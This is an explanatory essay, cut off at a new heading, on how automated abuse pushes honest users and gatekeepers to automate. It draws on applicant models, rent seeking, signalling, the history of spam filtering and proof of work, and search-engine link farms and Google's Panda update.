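# How abuse by automated agents forces honest people to automate

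## How abuse by some pushes everyone to automate

Many shared systems have a gatekeeper that decides what gets through. An employer chooses which applicants to interview, a search engine ranks pages, a stock exchange matches orders, an editor accepts or rejects manuscripts, and a website's owner admits or blocks visitors. Most of these systems developed when every item that reached the gatekeeper took somebody some effort, which kept the numbers down. Automation removes that limit. People who are willing to abuse the system can then flood it, deceive it or act faster than everyone else in it, and honest users who carry on by hand fall behind. Some of the honest users respond with defensive adoption, which means taking up automation mainly because other people's automation has put those without it at a disadvantage. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) uses the similar phrase "defensive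 automation" differently, to describe firms that cut payroll because other firms' layoffs have shrunk demand.

Usually, cheap automation first raises the volume of submissions. This puts honest users at a disadvantage, so they automate too. The gatekeeper then receives more than any staff can read and automates as well. Sometimes the gatekeeper installs a filter before most honest users have changed anything, and honest users then automate partly to get past it.

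The volume of submissions can rise without much ill will. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which models patent applications and scientific papers, places people who use AI on a continuum, from those who draft more quickly what they would have submitted anyway to those who submit as much as they can and generate whatever is likely to pass. They all have an incentive to add claims, pages and references, because broader and more comprehensive applications and papers tend to earn more. The effort of writing used to hold them back, but AI removes most of it, so submissions get longer as well as more numerous. The paper expects a slower shift where much of the work happens in the physical world, as in clinical trials and fieldwork, because AI cannot generate those parts.

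### One hundred applicants

Take 100 applicants who compete for 100 interviews. Each writes 10 applications by hand, so employers receive 1,000. Suppose that every application has the same chance of success, independently of the others. That chance is 100 in 1,000, or 0.1. An applicant ends up with no interview at all with probability 0.9^10, about 0.35, and so gets at least one with probability 0.65. In general, if T applications compete for the 100 interviews, a person who sends k of them has this chance of at least one:

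1 − (1 − 100/T)^k

Real applications differ in quality, but this example treats them as equally good so that sending more of them is the only way an applicant can improve their chances.

Now one applicant gets software that sends 100 applications. The total rises only to 1,090, and this applicant's chance of an interview goes from 0.65 to almost exactly 1, a gain of 0.35. Suppose an honest person would give up 0.5 in interview chance to avoid automating. This arbitrary figure covers the subscription, the hours of setting up and checking, and the discomfort of sending an enthusiastic letter to a firm the sender has never heard of. Because the gain is smaller than 0.5, the honest applicants all keep applying by hand. Abusers check nothing and feel no discomfort, so suppose they would give up less than 0.35 to avoid automating.

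Then 20 of the 100 turn out to be abusers, and each sends 100 applications. The total jumps to 2,800, and the position of an honest applicant changes completely. The table gives that person's chances under each choice, depending on what the others do, together with the time employers need at two minutes per application. (The gains come from unrounded figures.)

| What the others do | Applications, about | Chance by hand | Chance if automated | Gain from automating | Reading time |
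|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All write by hand | 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 33 hours |
| 20 abusers automate | 2,800 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 93 hours |
| All automate | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 333 hours |

With the abusers present, an honest applicant gains 0.67 by automating, at a cost of 0.5, so honest applicants switch. The incentive remains even when everyone else has automated, because a holdout then has a chance of 0.10 and would gain 0.54 by automating, which is still more than the cost.

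Every applicant therefore ends up sending 100 applications, and there are still only 100 interviews. An honest applicant now has a 0.63 chance of an interview but has paid 0.5 for it, leaving 0.13, compared with 0.65 at the start. If all 80 honest applicants had kept applying manually despite the abusers, each would have had 0.30. The abusers had a chance of about 0.97 for a while, but they also end at 0.63, slightly below where they began. Employers now spend 3 hours and 20 minutes reading applications per interview, up from 20 minutes, and only the software's sellers have gained.

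### Choices that pay only because others made them

Six abusers in a hundred applicants are enough to make the other 94 automate. Automating has a cost of 0.5. With five abusers, an honest applicant would gain only 0.49 from it, but with six the gain is 0.51. After the first honest applicant switches, the gain stays above 0.5 until everyone has automated.

Economists call actions strategic complements when one person's gain from acting grows as more others act the same way. The example only partly fits this definition. The gain rises from 0.35 to about 0.69 when a third of the applicants have automated, then falls to 0.54 as even 100 applications become a small share of the pile. But it never falls back below the cost, so automating remains worthwhile.

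The kind of problem depends on the cost of automating. Suppose the software gets easier to use and an honest person's cost drops from 0.5 to 0.3. The gain from automating is never less than 0.35, so automating is now worthwhile whatever anyone else does. All 100 applicants would automate even with no abusers among them, and would still end up worse off, at 0.63 minus 0.3. The economist Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, called this a many-person prisoner's dilemma, in which each person has a choice that is best regardless of what the others do, yet everyone would do better if all chose the opposite. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes such a case among firms, where rivals' automation lowers a firm's profit by an amount that the firm's own choice cannot affect. Each firm therefore automates just as much whatever it expects of the others, so its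 adoption is not defensive.

At a cost of 0.5, by contrast, two outcomes can last. If everyone writes by hand, no honest applicant wants to change, and if everyone has automated, nobody wants to go back. The abusers push the group from the first outcome to the second, and ending the abuse later does not reverse this. If the 20 abusers return to writing 10 applications by hand while the 80 honest applicants are still automated, each of the 80 gains about 0.59 by staying automated, so they all do.

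Honest applicants can return to writing by hand only if enough of them do it together. Schelling calculates the smallest group whose members would gain by holding back even if everyone else continued. In the example, if 34 of the automated honest applicants returned to writing by hand, each would have a chance slightly above the 0.13 that automation leaves them. Any one of them would do better by breaking the pact, so it needs some enforcement. Schelling's paper opens with ice hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet, did so because their opponents did, and would have happily accepted a league rule requiring helmets. In Banerjee and Wang's setting of firms and local demand, only a permanent tax or subsidy preserves human work if automating is always worthwhile. If it is worthwhile only because others automate, temporary support can be enough, since the better outcome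 sustains itself once people return to it. For the applicants, that outcome lasts only while someone keeps the abusers out, and only until the software becomes so cheap that automating is worthwhile whatever others do.

Experiments with about 2,000 parents of teenagers provide some direct evidence that people behave this way. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked the parents what they would pay for a three-month premium subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60, for their child's education. The researchers compared each stated price with a randomly drawn sum of money to decide whether the parent got the subscription or the money, which made it best to answer truthfully. Each parent answered for several scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in the state used AI. The price rose by an average of $1.83 for every ten percentage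 points of additional use, and was more than 60% higher in the 80% scenario than in the 20% scenario.

Some of the parents also read about a field experiment in which high school students with free access to AI later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when tested without it. Reading this changed the parents' beliefs but had almost no effect on what they would pay. It also raised the share who preferred a world in which no student could use AI from 44% to 57%. Follow-up experiments suggest that parents weren't simply taking popularity as a sign of quality, since higher use by others barely changed their opinion of the AI. The other teenagers were not abusers, so the study measures the pressure to keep up with anyone who automates, and it relies on scenarios in an online survey. Still, parents' willingness to pay more for AI because other students have it, while wishing that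 nobody did, is about as strong evidence of defensive adoption as a survey could provide.

A tool's sales don't show whether its buyers are better off because it exists. In the example, an honest applicant would pay up to 0.54 for the software once everyone else has it, but would be better off if it had never existed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a similar pattern for TikTok and Instagram. College students' valuations implied a benefit by the standard measure, but a net loss once the researchers counted the harm to people who stay off the platforms.

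### Spending that cancels out

An outcome like the applicants' can be bad in three ways. People may spend money and effort only to cancel out what others spend, which is offsetting spending. The gatekeeper may learn less about who or what is good. People may also lose human oversight, the practical ability to understand, check and overrule an automated system's decisions. These problems can occur together or alone, and they call for different remedies.

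The economist Gordon Tullock developed the theory of offsetting spending, beginning with a 1967 article on tariffs, monopoly and theft. *Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017) explains that theft shows the logic clearly. When a thief takes money, total income stays the same. The loss is the time and resources that many would-be thieves have already used up competing to be the one who succeeds, plus whatever owners spend on defending themselves.

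Tullock's model of 1980 treats such a contest as a lottery. Each contestant buys tickets, and the chance of winning equals the contestant's share of everything spent. Say that n contestants all value the prize at V. Someone who has spent e out of a total of E gains V(E − e)/E² in expected prize from one more dollar, and goes on spending until that figure drops to one dollar. All contestants are alike, so e is E/n, and the total comes out as

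E = V(n − 1)/n

Two contestants therefore spend 50% of the prize between them, ten spend 90%, and a hundred spend 99%. With ten contestants and a prize of $1,000, each spends $90 and wins $100 on average, for an average profit of $10.

The formula also explains why cheaper tools need not save anyone money. If software cuts the price of a ticket to a tenth, contestants still spend exactly as much as before, because their odds depend only on their share of the total. They buy ten times as many tickets, and the gatekeeper has to handle all of them.

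Actual contests often waste less than this. Tullock remarked that he saw less such spending than the size of the prizes would suggest. Unequal stakes reduce spending. In the same model, two contestants who both value the prize at $1,000 spend $500 between them, but if one of them values it at only $250, they spend $200. According to Hillman and Long, a cap on each contestant's spending can also keep the total below the value of the prize, at least in the version of the contest where the highest spender always wins. A limit on applications per person is one such cap. Open entry, however, pushes total spending up towards the full value of the prize, and cheap automation makes entry easier.

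The same pressure can arise without an abuser. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models the pre-doctoral academic job market, in which senior researchers adopt AI to raise the visible output of their assistants, who compete for places. Each adoption makes every other pair of researcher and assistant look slightly worse. In the model's only equilibrium, everyone adopts, the standard rises, and competition cancels the gains. In practice the gains may not disappear entirely, because extra research can be useful, whereas the 9,000 extra job applications in the example are useful to nobody. In that example, each of the 80 honest applicants spends 0.5 on a chance worth 0.63, so competing uses up nearly four-fifths of the chance's value.

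### Signals that stop informing

The applicants in the example were all alike, so employers had nothing to learn from their letters. Employers usually do hope to learn something, so it matters why letters were ever informative. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard explanation. An employer can't see how productive an applicant is, but can see what the applicant chose to do, such as getting an education. Such a choice is a costly signal, an action that reveals quality because it is harder or more expensive for people who lack it. If the action is equally hard and expensive for everyone, everyone will do the same amount of it, and the employer can't tell applicants apart.

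In Spence's example, less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. An amount y of education costs the less able y and the able y/2, in money and effort, and doesn't increase what either group produces. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less able get no education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the able get y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2. In that range, only the able get the education, so the employer's belief that it indicates higher productivity is correct.

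If a tool lowers the less able group's cost to y/2 as well, both groups get the education when y* is below 2 and neither does when y* is above 2, so no threshold separates them any longer. The tool doesn't change anyone's productivity, but it removes the difference in cost that made education informative about ability.

Whether losing a signal is bad depends on what the signal cost. Suppose the two groups are equally large. Without any signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With the signal, the less able get 1 and the able get 2 minus a cost of more than 0.5, so both groups end up with less than 1.5. Everyone would prefer no signalling. The example somewhat understates the value of signals because it leaves out the benefit of putting the right person in the right job, which is large in surgery or engineering. But it does show that people can be better off when a signal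 stops working, provided they stop paying for it.

*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) studies an employer who sees credentials and work history and can also ask for "reports", such as cover letters or take-home assignments. Inflating a report takes effort, but some applicants can do it with far less effort than others, for reasons unrelated to the job. A good report may therefore come from a good applicant or from someone who is good at inflating. As this ability varies more among people with the same credentials, the best hiring rule, counting applicants' effort as well as the employer's benefit, approaches ignoring reports and hiring on credentials alone. The proof covers every possible rule, including those that select people by lottery. It assumes that skill at inflating is unrelated to real quality among applicants with the same credentials, which is debatable because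 the paper cites evidence that AI helps weaker writers most.

Qian and Yu also find that an employer who cares only about the quality of the hires has no reason to drop a requirement that has become useless, because the applicants do the work. Applicants keep producing the reports, the employer hires almost the same people as it would have without them, and the wasted effort can approach the whole value of getting the job. Qian and Yu suggest hiring the people with the strongest records without a report and giving some of the others the option of submitting one. However, first-time job seekers may have no record to offer, as *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) warns. It found that employers turned from cover letters to work histories after an AI writing tool was introduced.

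### Oversight, and when a filter is enough

At 10,000 applications and two minutes each, reading takes 333 hours, more than eight working weeks for one person. An employer who sticks to the original 33 hours has 12 seconds per application. Somebody can still approve a list that software has drawn up, but in 12 seconds nobody can work out why it ranked one person above another or judge whether it was right. Human oversight can disappear in this way even if the software chooses well. If the software starts choosing badly, the people in charge are poorly placed to notice, because they no longer read the applications it rejects.

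Automation by the gatekeeper can also stop this process early. In the example with 20 abusers, employers could adopt a cheap filter before any honest applicant has switched. If it discards nine in ten automated applications and no handwritten ones, each abuser gets 10 applications read, the same as everybody else. The pile shrinks to 1,000, reading time returns to 33 hours, and an honest applicant's chance returns to 0.65. An honest applicant who automated would face the same filter, so they would spend 0.5 on automating and gain nothing. In this benign case, no honest applicant automates, the letters remain as informative as before, and a person still reads every one that passes the filter.

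It depends on two things that a real filter may lack. One is a low rate of false positives, meaning honest people or items wrongly treated as abusive. The same average rate can affect people very differently, depending on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the filter wrongly discards one handwritten application in five. If the errors fall at random, each honest applicant has 8 applications read instead of 10, as part of a smaller pile, and the chance of an interview is 0.64, hardly a change. If the errors always fall on the same 16 people, perhaps because of how they write, those 16 have no chance and the other 64 honest applicants have a chance of 0.72.

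The other condition is that abusers can't make up for the filter by sending more applications. An abuser who raises the number from 100 to 1,000 gets 100 past the filter again, and an honest applicant's chance returns to 0.30. The filter keeps working only if it identifies the sender, so that further applications from the same source are worthless, or if each extra application requires money or effort from the abuser.

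## Email spam and the choice between filtering and charging, from 1992

To prevent email spam, some people proposed making senders use computing time or pay money to send messages, and others wrote software to recognise and discard spam.

Spam, meaning unsolicited bulk email, pays because sending is almost free. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) puts the cost of advertising by post at $250 or more per thousand letters, and the going price of spam delivery at under $80 per million emails. An advertiser who earns $50 on each sale therefore needs one buyer per 200 letters to break even, but only one or two per million emails. Most of the burden falls on the recipients, and the sender doesn't compensate them. If a million people each take a second to delete a message, they lose about 278 hours in total.

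### Paying with computer time

Dwork and Naor made the earliest well-known proposal to charge email senders in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), after one of them returned from a brief vacation to 241 messages. They disliked cash postage because a note between friends should not cost as much as a stamp, and they doubted that a law could define unwanted mail. They proposed instead that the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message. This is proof of work, a small computation required of each sender or visitor that takes little computing time once but a lot in bulk.

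The puzzle must take moderate effort to solve, say 10 seconds, and almost none to check, say a hundredth of a second. Solving many puzzles together must also take no less work per puzzle, or bulk senders would have an advantage. One candidate proposed in 1992 is finding a square root modulo a prime p. Given x, the sender looks for a y whose square leaves the remainder x when divided by p. If p is 23 and x is 13, y can be 6, because 36 leaves the remainder 13. Checking y takes one multiplication, but when p is 1,024 bits long, every known way of finding y takes about a thousand multiplications or more.

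To send a message, the sender's program condenses the text, the time and the recipient's address into a short number, solves the puzzle for that number and attaches the answer. The recipient's program discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is out of date. Because each puzzle depends on the recipient's address, writing to a million people means solving a million puzzles. Dwork and Naor would let recipients exempt frequent correspondents from the puzzle, and let legitimate bulk mailers pay a fee to a trusted agent who holds a secret shortcut for solving it.

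The programmer Adam Back proposed Hashcash in 1997 without knowing of this work. It needs no central authority and no secret. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) builds the puzzle on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that nobody can predict without computing it. The sender's program hashes the recipient's address, the date and an arbitrary number together. If the hash doesn't begin with n zeros, the program changes the number and tries again. Nobody can do much better than trial and error, as Cook (2018) explains in *What is proof-of-work?*, so finding a solution takes 2^n attempts on average, while checking it takes one hash. With n = 20, the sender needs about a million attempts, and each further zero doubles the work. The recipient's program also keeps a record of recent solutions so that nobody can use one twice.

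Suppose a puzzle takes 10 seconds and a computer costs $1 a day to own and run. One machine working around the clock can then send 8,640 messages a day.

| Sender | Messages a day | Computing time | Machines needed | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 30 | 5 minutes | The one already on the desk | Under 1 cent |
| A charity's newsletter | 100,000 | 278 hours | 12 | $12 |
| A spammer | 10 million | 27,778 hours | 1,157 | $1,157 |

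If advertisers pay the spammer 0.005 cents per message, the day's income is $500 and the business fails. At 0.1 cents, the income is $10,000 and the business does very well. The scheme therefore depends on how much a spam message is worth and on who pays for the machines.

### Other people's computers

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, worked out how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists. Spammers at the time charged around 0.005 cents per message, but they had once charged as much as 0.1 cents, and products with a high profit margin could support that price again. To make spamming unprofitable even at 0.1 cents, the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds, limiting each machine to 2,000 messages a day. That limit is 33 times what an average honest machine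 sends. But spammers would buy fast computers while everyone else used what they had, and even puzzles designed to narrow the gap left a factor of four between fast and slow machines, which reduces the margin to about eight times.

Spammers also didn't need to buy anything, because they could take over other people's badly protected computers and leave the owners to pay for the electricity. Laurie and Clayton assumed a pool of a million such machines, which was plausible given that year's virus outbreaks. Keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate mail would then mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day by requiring a puzzle that takes nearly six minutes to solve for each message. That limit is only four times average honest use.

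Some people send far more email than the average. Laurie and Clayton examined one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Although 93.5% sent fewer than 60 messages, the tighter limit would have prevented 1.56% of customers from sending some of their mail, and the looser one 0.62%. Counted by the hour, the shares rise to 13% and 5%, because many people switch on their computers shortly before they write and have little time to solve puzzles, whereas a spammer's machines solve them all night.

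Back objected that the calculation ignored proposals to require proof of work only for a first contact. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that he and Clayton had set out to test proof of work by itself, and that such additions bring many complications. Back had a point, since Dwork and Naor's original scheme already exempted frequent correspondents. But such an exemption works only if the recipient's program can verify the sender, and in 2004 almost anyone could forge a sender's address. Clayton recalled in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* that Bill Gates was at one time promising that spam would be dealt with within months, but proof of work never became a general condition for sending email. Its main use has been in Bitcoin, and website owners have recently revived it against web crawlers.

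### Paying with a deposit

A puzzle takes the same amount of computation whether or not the recipient wants the message. In Spence's terms, it works poorly as a costly signal because it is no harder for the abuser than for anyone else. In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) proposed a charge that depends on the recipient's judgment of the message. Under their "attention bond", a recipient names a sum that any unknown sender must deposit before a message is delivered. After reading the message, the recipient either returns the money or keeps it. Known senders go on a list and deposit nothing.

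If senders post a 5-cent bond with each message, a sender whose recipients keep 2% of the bonds pays an average of a tenth of a cent per message. A spammer whose recipients keep 90% pays an average of 4.5 cents, or $45,000 for a million messages, and faster computers don't reduce that cost.

Loder and colleagues also compared the bond with an imaginary filter that never makes a mistake, and found that the bond can do better. Suppose reading a message takes 2 cents' worth of the recipient's attention, and reaching that person is worth 10 cents to the sender. The filter blocks the message. With a 5-cent bond that the recipient keeps, the sender gains 5 cents and the recipient gains 3.

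However, recipients may ask for too much. Suppose messages are worth between 0 and 10 cents to their senders, with all values equally likely, and cost the recipient 2 cents on average. By the paper's formulas, the socially ideal bond is 2 cents, which stops only the fifth of messages that do more harm than good. But a recipient who keeps every deposit does best by demanding 6 cents, which stops three-fifths of messages. Loder and colleagues still expect recipients to return many deposits, because people who always keep the money drive away senders they would like to hear from.

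The practical objections look stronger than the theoretical ones. In *Attention Bonds* (2008), on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, John Levine expected swindlers to trick people into writing to them and then collect the deposits. Bonds on one message in a hundred would have required something like a thousand times as many payments as the roughly 500,000 a day that PayPal then handled. A two-dollar deposit would also have been a large part of a week's spare income for someone in an internet café in Ghana, who probably had no bank account to pay it from. Lim (2008) added in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* that hijacked computers might also defeat bonds, because whoever controls a computer may be able to spend its owner's deposits.

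Levine also passed on an argument against charging for email that, in hindsight, is decisive. Any payment system has to identify senders to charge and pay the right people. Once receivers know who the senders are, they can judge them by their record and don't need the payments.

### Filters that learn from everyone's mail

Early filters applied handwritten rules. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules. A single rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly caught 1.2% of the legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam proved very hard to catch without more false positives. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reported much better results from a program that counted words. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) credited two papers from 1998 with using this method first.

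The program starts with a collection of spam and a collection of legitimate mail, each containing about 4,000 messages. For a word that occurs 400 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail, Graham doubles the second count to guard against false positives. The two rates are then 400/4,000, or 0.1, and 20/4,000, or 0.005. The probability that a message with this word is spam is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.005), or about 0.95.

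When a message arrives, the program picks out the 15 words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them by Bayes' rule, which gives this kind of filter its name. For two words with probabilities a and b, the combined figure is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. Together they give 0.9603/(0.9603 + 0.0003), or 99.97%. Innocent words lower the score just as strongly. The programming language names "Perl" and "Python" each had a probability of 0.01, and a message with all four words would score about 25%, far below the 90% at which Graham's program treated a message as spam. The formula treats each word as independent evidence, which is not quite true of language, but it works well enough. Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and had no false positives.

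Those results came from one person's mail, and Graham wanted every user to have a separately trained filter. Spammers could not then tune a message to get past all of them, because a word like "Perl" would help only with programmers. Instead, most email moved to a few large providers that filter for all their users. Suppose a spam campaign reaches one account in a hundred, and one recipient in a hundred reports it. A provider with 1,000 accounts receives 10 copies and probably no reports. A provider with 100 million accounts receives a million copies and 10,000 reports, and can block the rest of the campaign after the first few hundred reports. It can also spread the cost of its engineers over far more users. In the working-paper version of *The Economics of Spam*, Reiley and Rao (2012) name such economies of scale as one reason a few companies came to provide most email.

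In 2008 Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and followed its messages to their destinations. The big webmail services filtered the campaigns very well, but a large number of small domains appeared to have no effective protection. Shared blacklists of sending machines helped those who used them. One such list included 81% of the roughly 41,000 Storm machines that sent delivery reports. Some machines were listed only after the researchers had seen them receive instructions, and half of those were listed within an hour and a half.

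Each improvement in filtering also made spammers change their methods, so spending by one side offset spending by the other. According to Kanich and colleagues, blacklists led to the growth of large networks of hijacked machines, and content filters led spammers to vary each message's wording automatically and to send more spam. Loder and colleagues cite internet providers who saw spammers adapt to a changed filter in as little as two hours.

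### What spam earned and what it cost

The researchers inside Storm also replaced the links in some of its messages with links to harmless copies of the advertised sites, and counted the visitors who tried to buy. Over 26 days, almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88. That is one attempted purchase per 12.5 million emails, and just under $8 of revenue per million. The researchers controlled about 1.5% of Storm's output, and estimated that the whole campaign could have brought in about $3.5 million a year if it had run continuously. They warn strongly against applying their figures to other spam.

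At $80 per million, hiring somebody to send those messages would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times what they brought in. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so paid only for their own programmers. A fee of a thousandth of a cent per message, or $10 per million, would have exceeded the revenue. Laurie and Clayton had allowed for advertisers who would pay a hundred times that. If the figures are at all typical, their first argument, about profit, was probably too pessimistic about charging, at least for mail that already had to get past filters. Their second argument still holds, because requiring computer time for each message doesn't deter people who use stolen computers.

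In the published version of their paper, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $100 lost to society for every dollar of revenue. In the working paper, they estimate that this ratio is three times that of car theft. The true ratio for spam is probably higher, because the estimate compares American costs with worldwide revenue. The costs include wasted time, important messages lost in junk folders, and more than five times the server capacity that email would otherwise need, according to a passage that Hern (2012) quotes in *The economics of spam*. The cost to users is the least certain part of the estimate. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) describes the calculation as the number of spam messages that get past the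 filters multiplied by a cost for each, so the result depends heavily on the value assigned to a few seconds of someone's time.

In Tullock's contests, total spending stays below the value of the prize because everyone is spending to win it. Spam recipients are instead protecting their own time and correspondence, which are worth far more than the spammer's $200 million, so defence can cost many times what the attacker takes in.

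### Knowing the sender

For most of this period, receivers had no reliable way to check who had sent a message. Three standards now let them do much of that checking. The owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail (SPF), and those servers add a cryptographic signature to each message (DKIM). DMARC lets the owner tell receivers what to do with messages whose visible sender address is confirmed by neither check. These standards don't prove that a sender is honest, since a spammer can register a new domain and authenticate its mail. But they let a provider keep a record of past behaviour for a domain that others can't easily impersonate, and a new domain starts without a good record.

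In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Google defines bulk senders as those who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must also offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam reports from recipients below 0.3% of messages. Microsoft introduced similar authentication requirements for its consumer mail services in May 2025. The complaint limit works somewhat like an attention bond, because recipients' objections penalize the sender. However, the sender loses access to inboxes instead of a deposit, and the mail provider sets the penalty. Nobody needs a bank account, and the rules hardly affect a person who writes 30 messages a day.

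Language models have changed the writing of spam more than its volume. In June 2025 the security company Barracuda, working with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago, estimated that AI had written 51% of the spam in its data by April of that year. The figure was 14% for attacks that impersonate a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. These estimates are approximate because the detector was trained on the assumption that people wrote the messages sent before ChatGPT's release. Language models did little to help bulk spammers send more, because the Storm botnet was already generating a unique version of every message from templates in 2008.

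AI makes more difference to phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving up a password or money. A convincing message to one particular person used to take research and careful writing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent test messages to 101 volunteers. The fully automated messages got 54% of their recipients to click on a link, the same share as messages by human experts, compared with 12% for generic messages. Graham was confident in filtering by content mainly because spammers must deliver a sales pitch, and sales pitches are easy to recognise. The experiment didn't test whether messages could get past a filter, but it weakens his argument, because a phishing message can look like an ordinary invoice instead of a sales pitch. Filters then have to rely more on who sent the message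 and where its links lead.

Bulk spam is largely contained, and most people can use email without sorting through it by hand. Filters deserve much of the credit, but honest correspondents also had no reason to respond to spam by sending more email themselves. An applicant who sends 100 applications has a better chance than one who sends 10, but a person writing to a friend gains nothing by sending the same letter 100 times. The people who had to adopt defenses were mainly mail providers and legitimate bulk senders, who now have to maintain authentication and watch their complaint rates. Targeted fraud is less contained. The FBI recorded $2.77 billion in American losses to business email fraud in 2024, many times Rao and Reiley's estimate of worldwide spam revenue.

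Relying on filters to contain spam lets a few companies decide which senders reach most people's inboxes. A small organisation that runs its own mail server has to satisfy their rules, and may be penalised for what a previous user of its network address did. Filters also lose legitimate mail. Laurie and Clayton estimated that people exchanged about 25 billion legitimate messages a day in 2004. At that volume, even one error in a thousand would have misplaced 25 million of them daily. Graham observed that false positives become more dangerous as filters improve, because users stop looking through what the filter has caught. According to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), email providers screened out the overwhelming majority of about 100 billion spam messages a day before they reached even the junk folder, so recipients couldn't check those messages for legitimate mail.

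## Search engines and content made to rank, from 1998

Unlike email users, web publishers have to keep up with their competitors, because a page that moves up in search results pushes another one down. A publisher who leaves a page unchanged can lose readers when competitors adjust theirs to rank higher.

A search engine can't directly observe whether a page is useful, so it ranks pages by a measure that usually goes along with usefulness. Once a high rank is worth money, publishers try to improve whatever the engine measures, which is often cheaper than improving the page. The measure then becomes a poorer guide to usefulness. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

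Early search engines ranked pages mostly by how well their words matched the query. A page that repeated "cheap flights" fifty times could rank above a good page that used the phrase a few times. Google, founded in 1998, also used the links between pages. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) describes this as more effective than the keyword approach, and Lycos and Excite, two earlier engines, lost ground.

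### Counting links

Brin and Page (1998) presented Google in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine* as a prototype that covered at least 24 million pages. Its ranking relied on the idea that people tend to link to pages they think are good. Links were a harder signal to fake than keywords, because the owner of a bad page could repeat keywords at will but could not easily persuade strangers to link to it.

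Google's formula, PageRank, also gives more weight to links from pages that rank highly. *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor* (Boldi, Vigna and Santini) explains PageRank with an imaginary surfer. At each step the surfer follows a random link on the current page with probability α, commonly 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run.

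Suppose the web has three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Random jumps give each page 0.15/3, or 0.05, and the rest comes through links:

A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C

B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A/2

C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B)

The solution puts C first and B last. Suppose B's owner then sets up a small link farm, a group of pages that exist only to raise another page's rank. The farm has two empty pages that link only to B, and B links only to them.

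| Page | PageRank before | PageRank with the farm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Each empty page | – | 0.21 |

A surfer who reaches B now circles between B and the empty pages until the next random jump. B has gone from last place to first, although nobody else rates it more highly than before. A farm has to be much larger to affect rankings on a web of billions of pages, but software can generate pages in bulk.

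In *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina used "web spamming" to mean any attempt to mislead search engines into ranking a page higher than it deserves. They wrote that it had recently increased dramatically and was making search results worse. The same year, Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques* dismissed a Stanford report on link farms because people in the trade already knew the methods well.

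### Content farms and the Panda update

Content farms looked up what people were searching for and produced cheap articles to match, without needing to fake links. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) gives eHow as an example. Content farm articles answered the query, at least in the sense that they were about the right subject, so neither keywords nor links reliably distinguished them from good ones.

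In February 2011 Google introduced a change, later called Panda, that was meant to judge the quality of whole sites. According to the announcement quoted in Fortune (2011), it lowered the rankings of sites that copied their content or added little for users, and raised those of sites with original research, reporting and analysis. It noticeably affected 11.8% of queries in the United States. Google extended it to other languages that August, and *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported that it typically had a noticeable effect on 6–9% of queries. In January 2012, Search Engine Watch's *Search Engines Are Winning the War on Content Farms* (2012) described a study with similar results for Google and Bing.

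Panda also drew complaints about false positives. Wikipedia's *Google Panda* describes forums full of publishers who said that sites copying their work now outranked them, and Google publicly asked for examples. These complaints don't show how common such errors were. Search specialists cited by Search Engine Watch thought the sites Panda hit generally had real faults, such as thin or duplicate articles and too many advertisements. But Panda reached well beyond content farms. It affected sites of all sizes and shaped what publishers wrote for years, according to Search Engine Land's *Lookback* (2024).

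### Why honest publishers optimise

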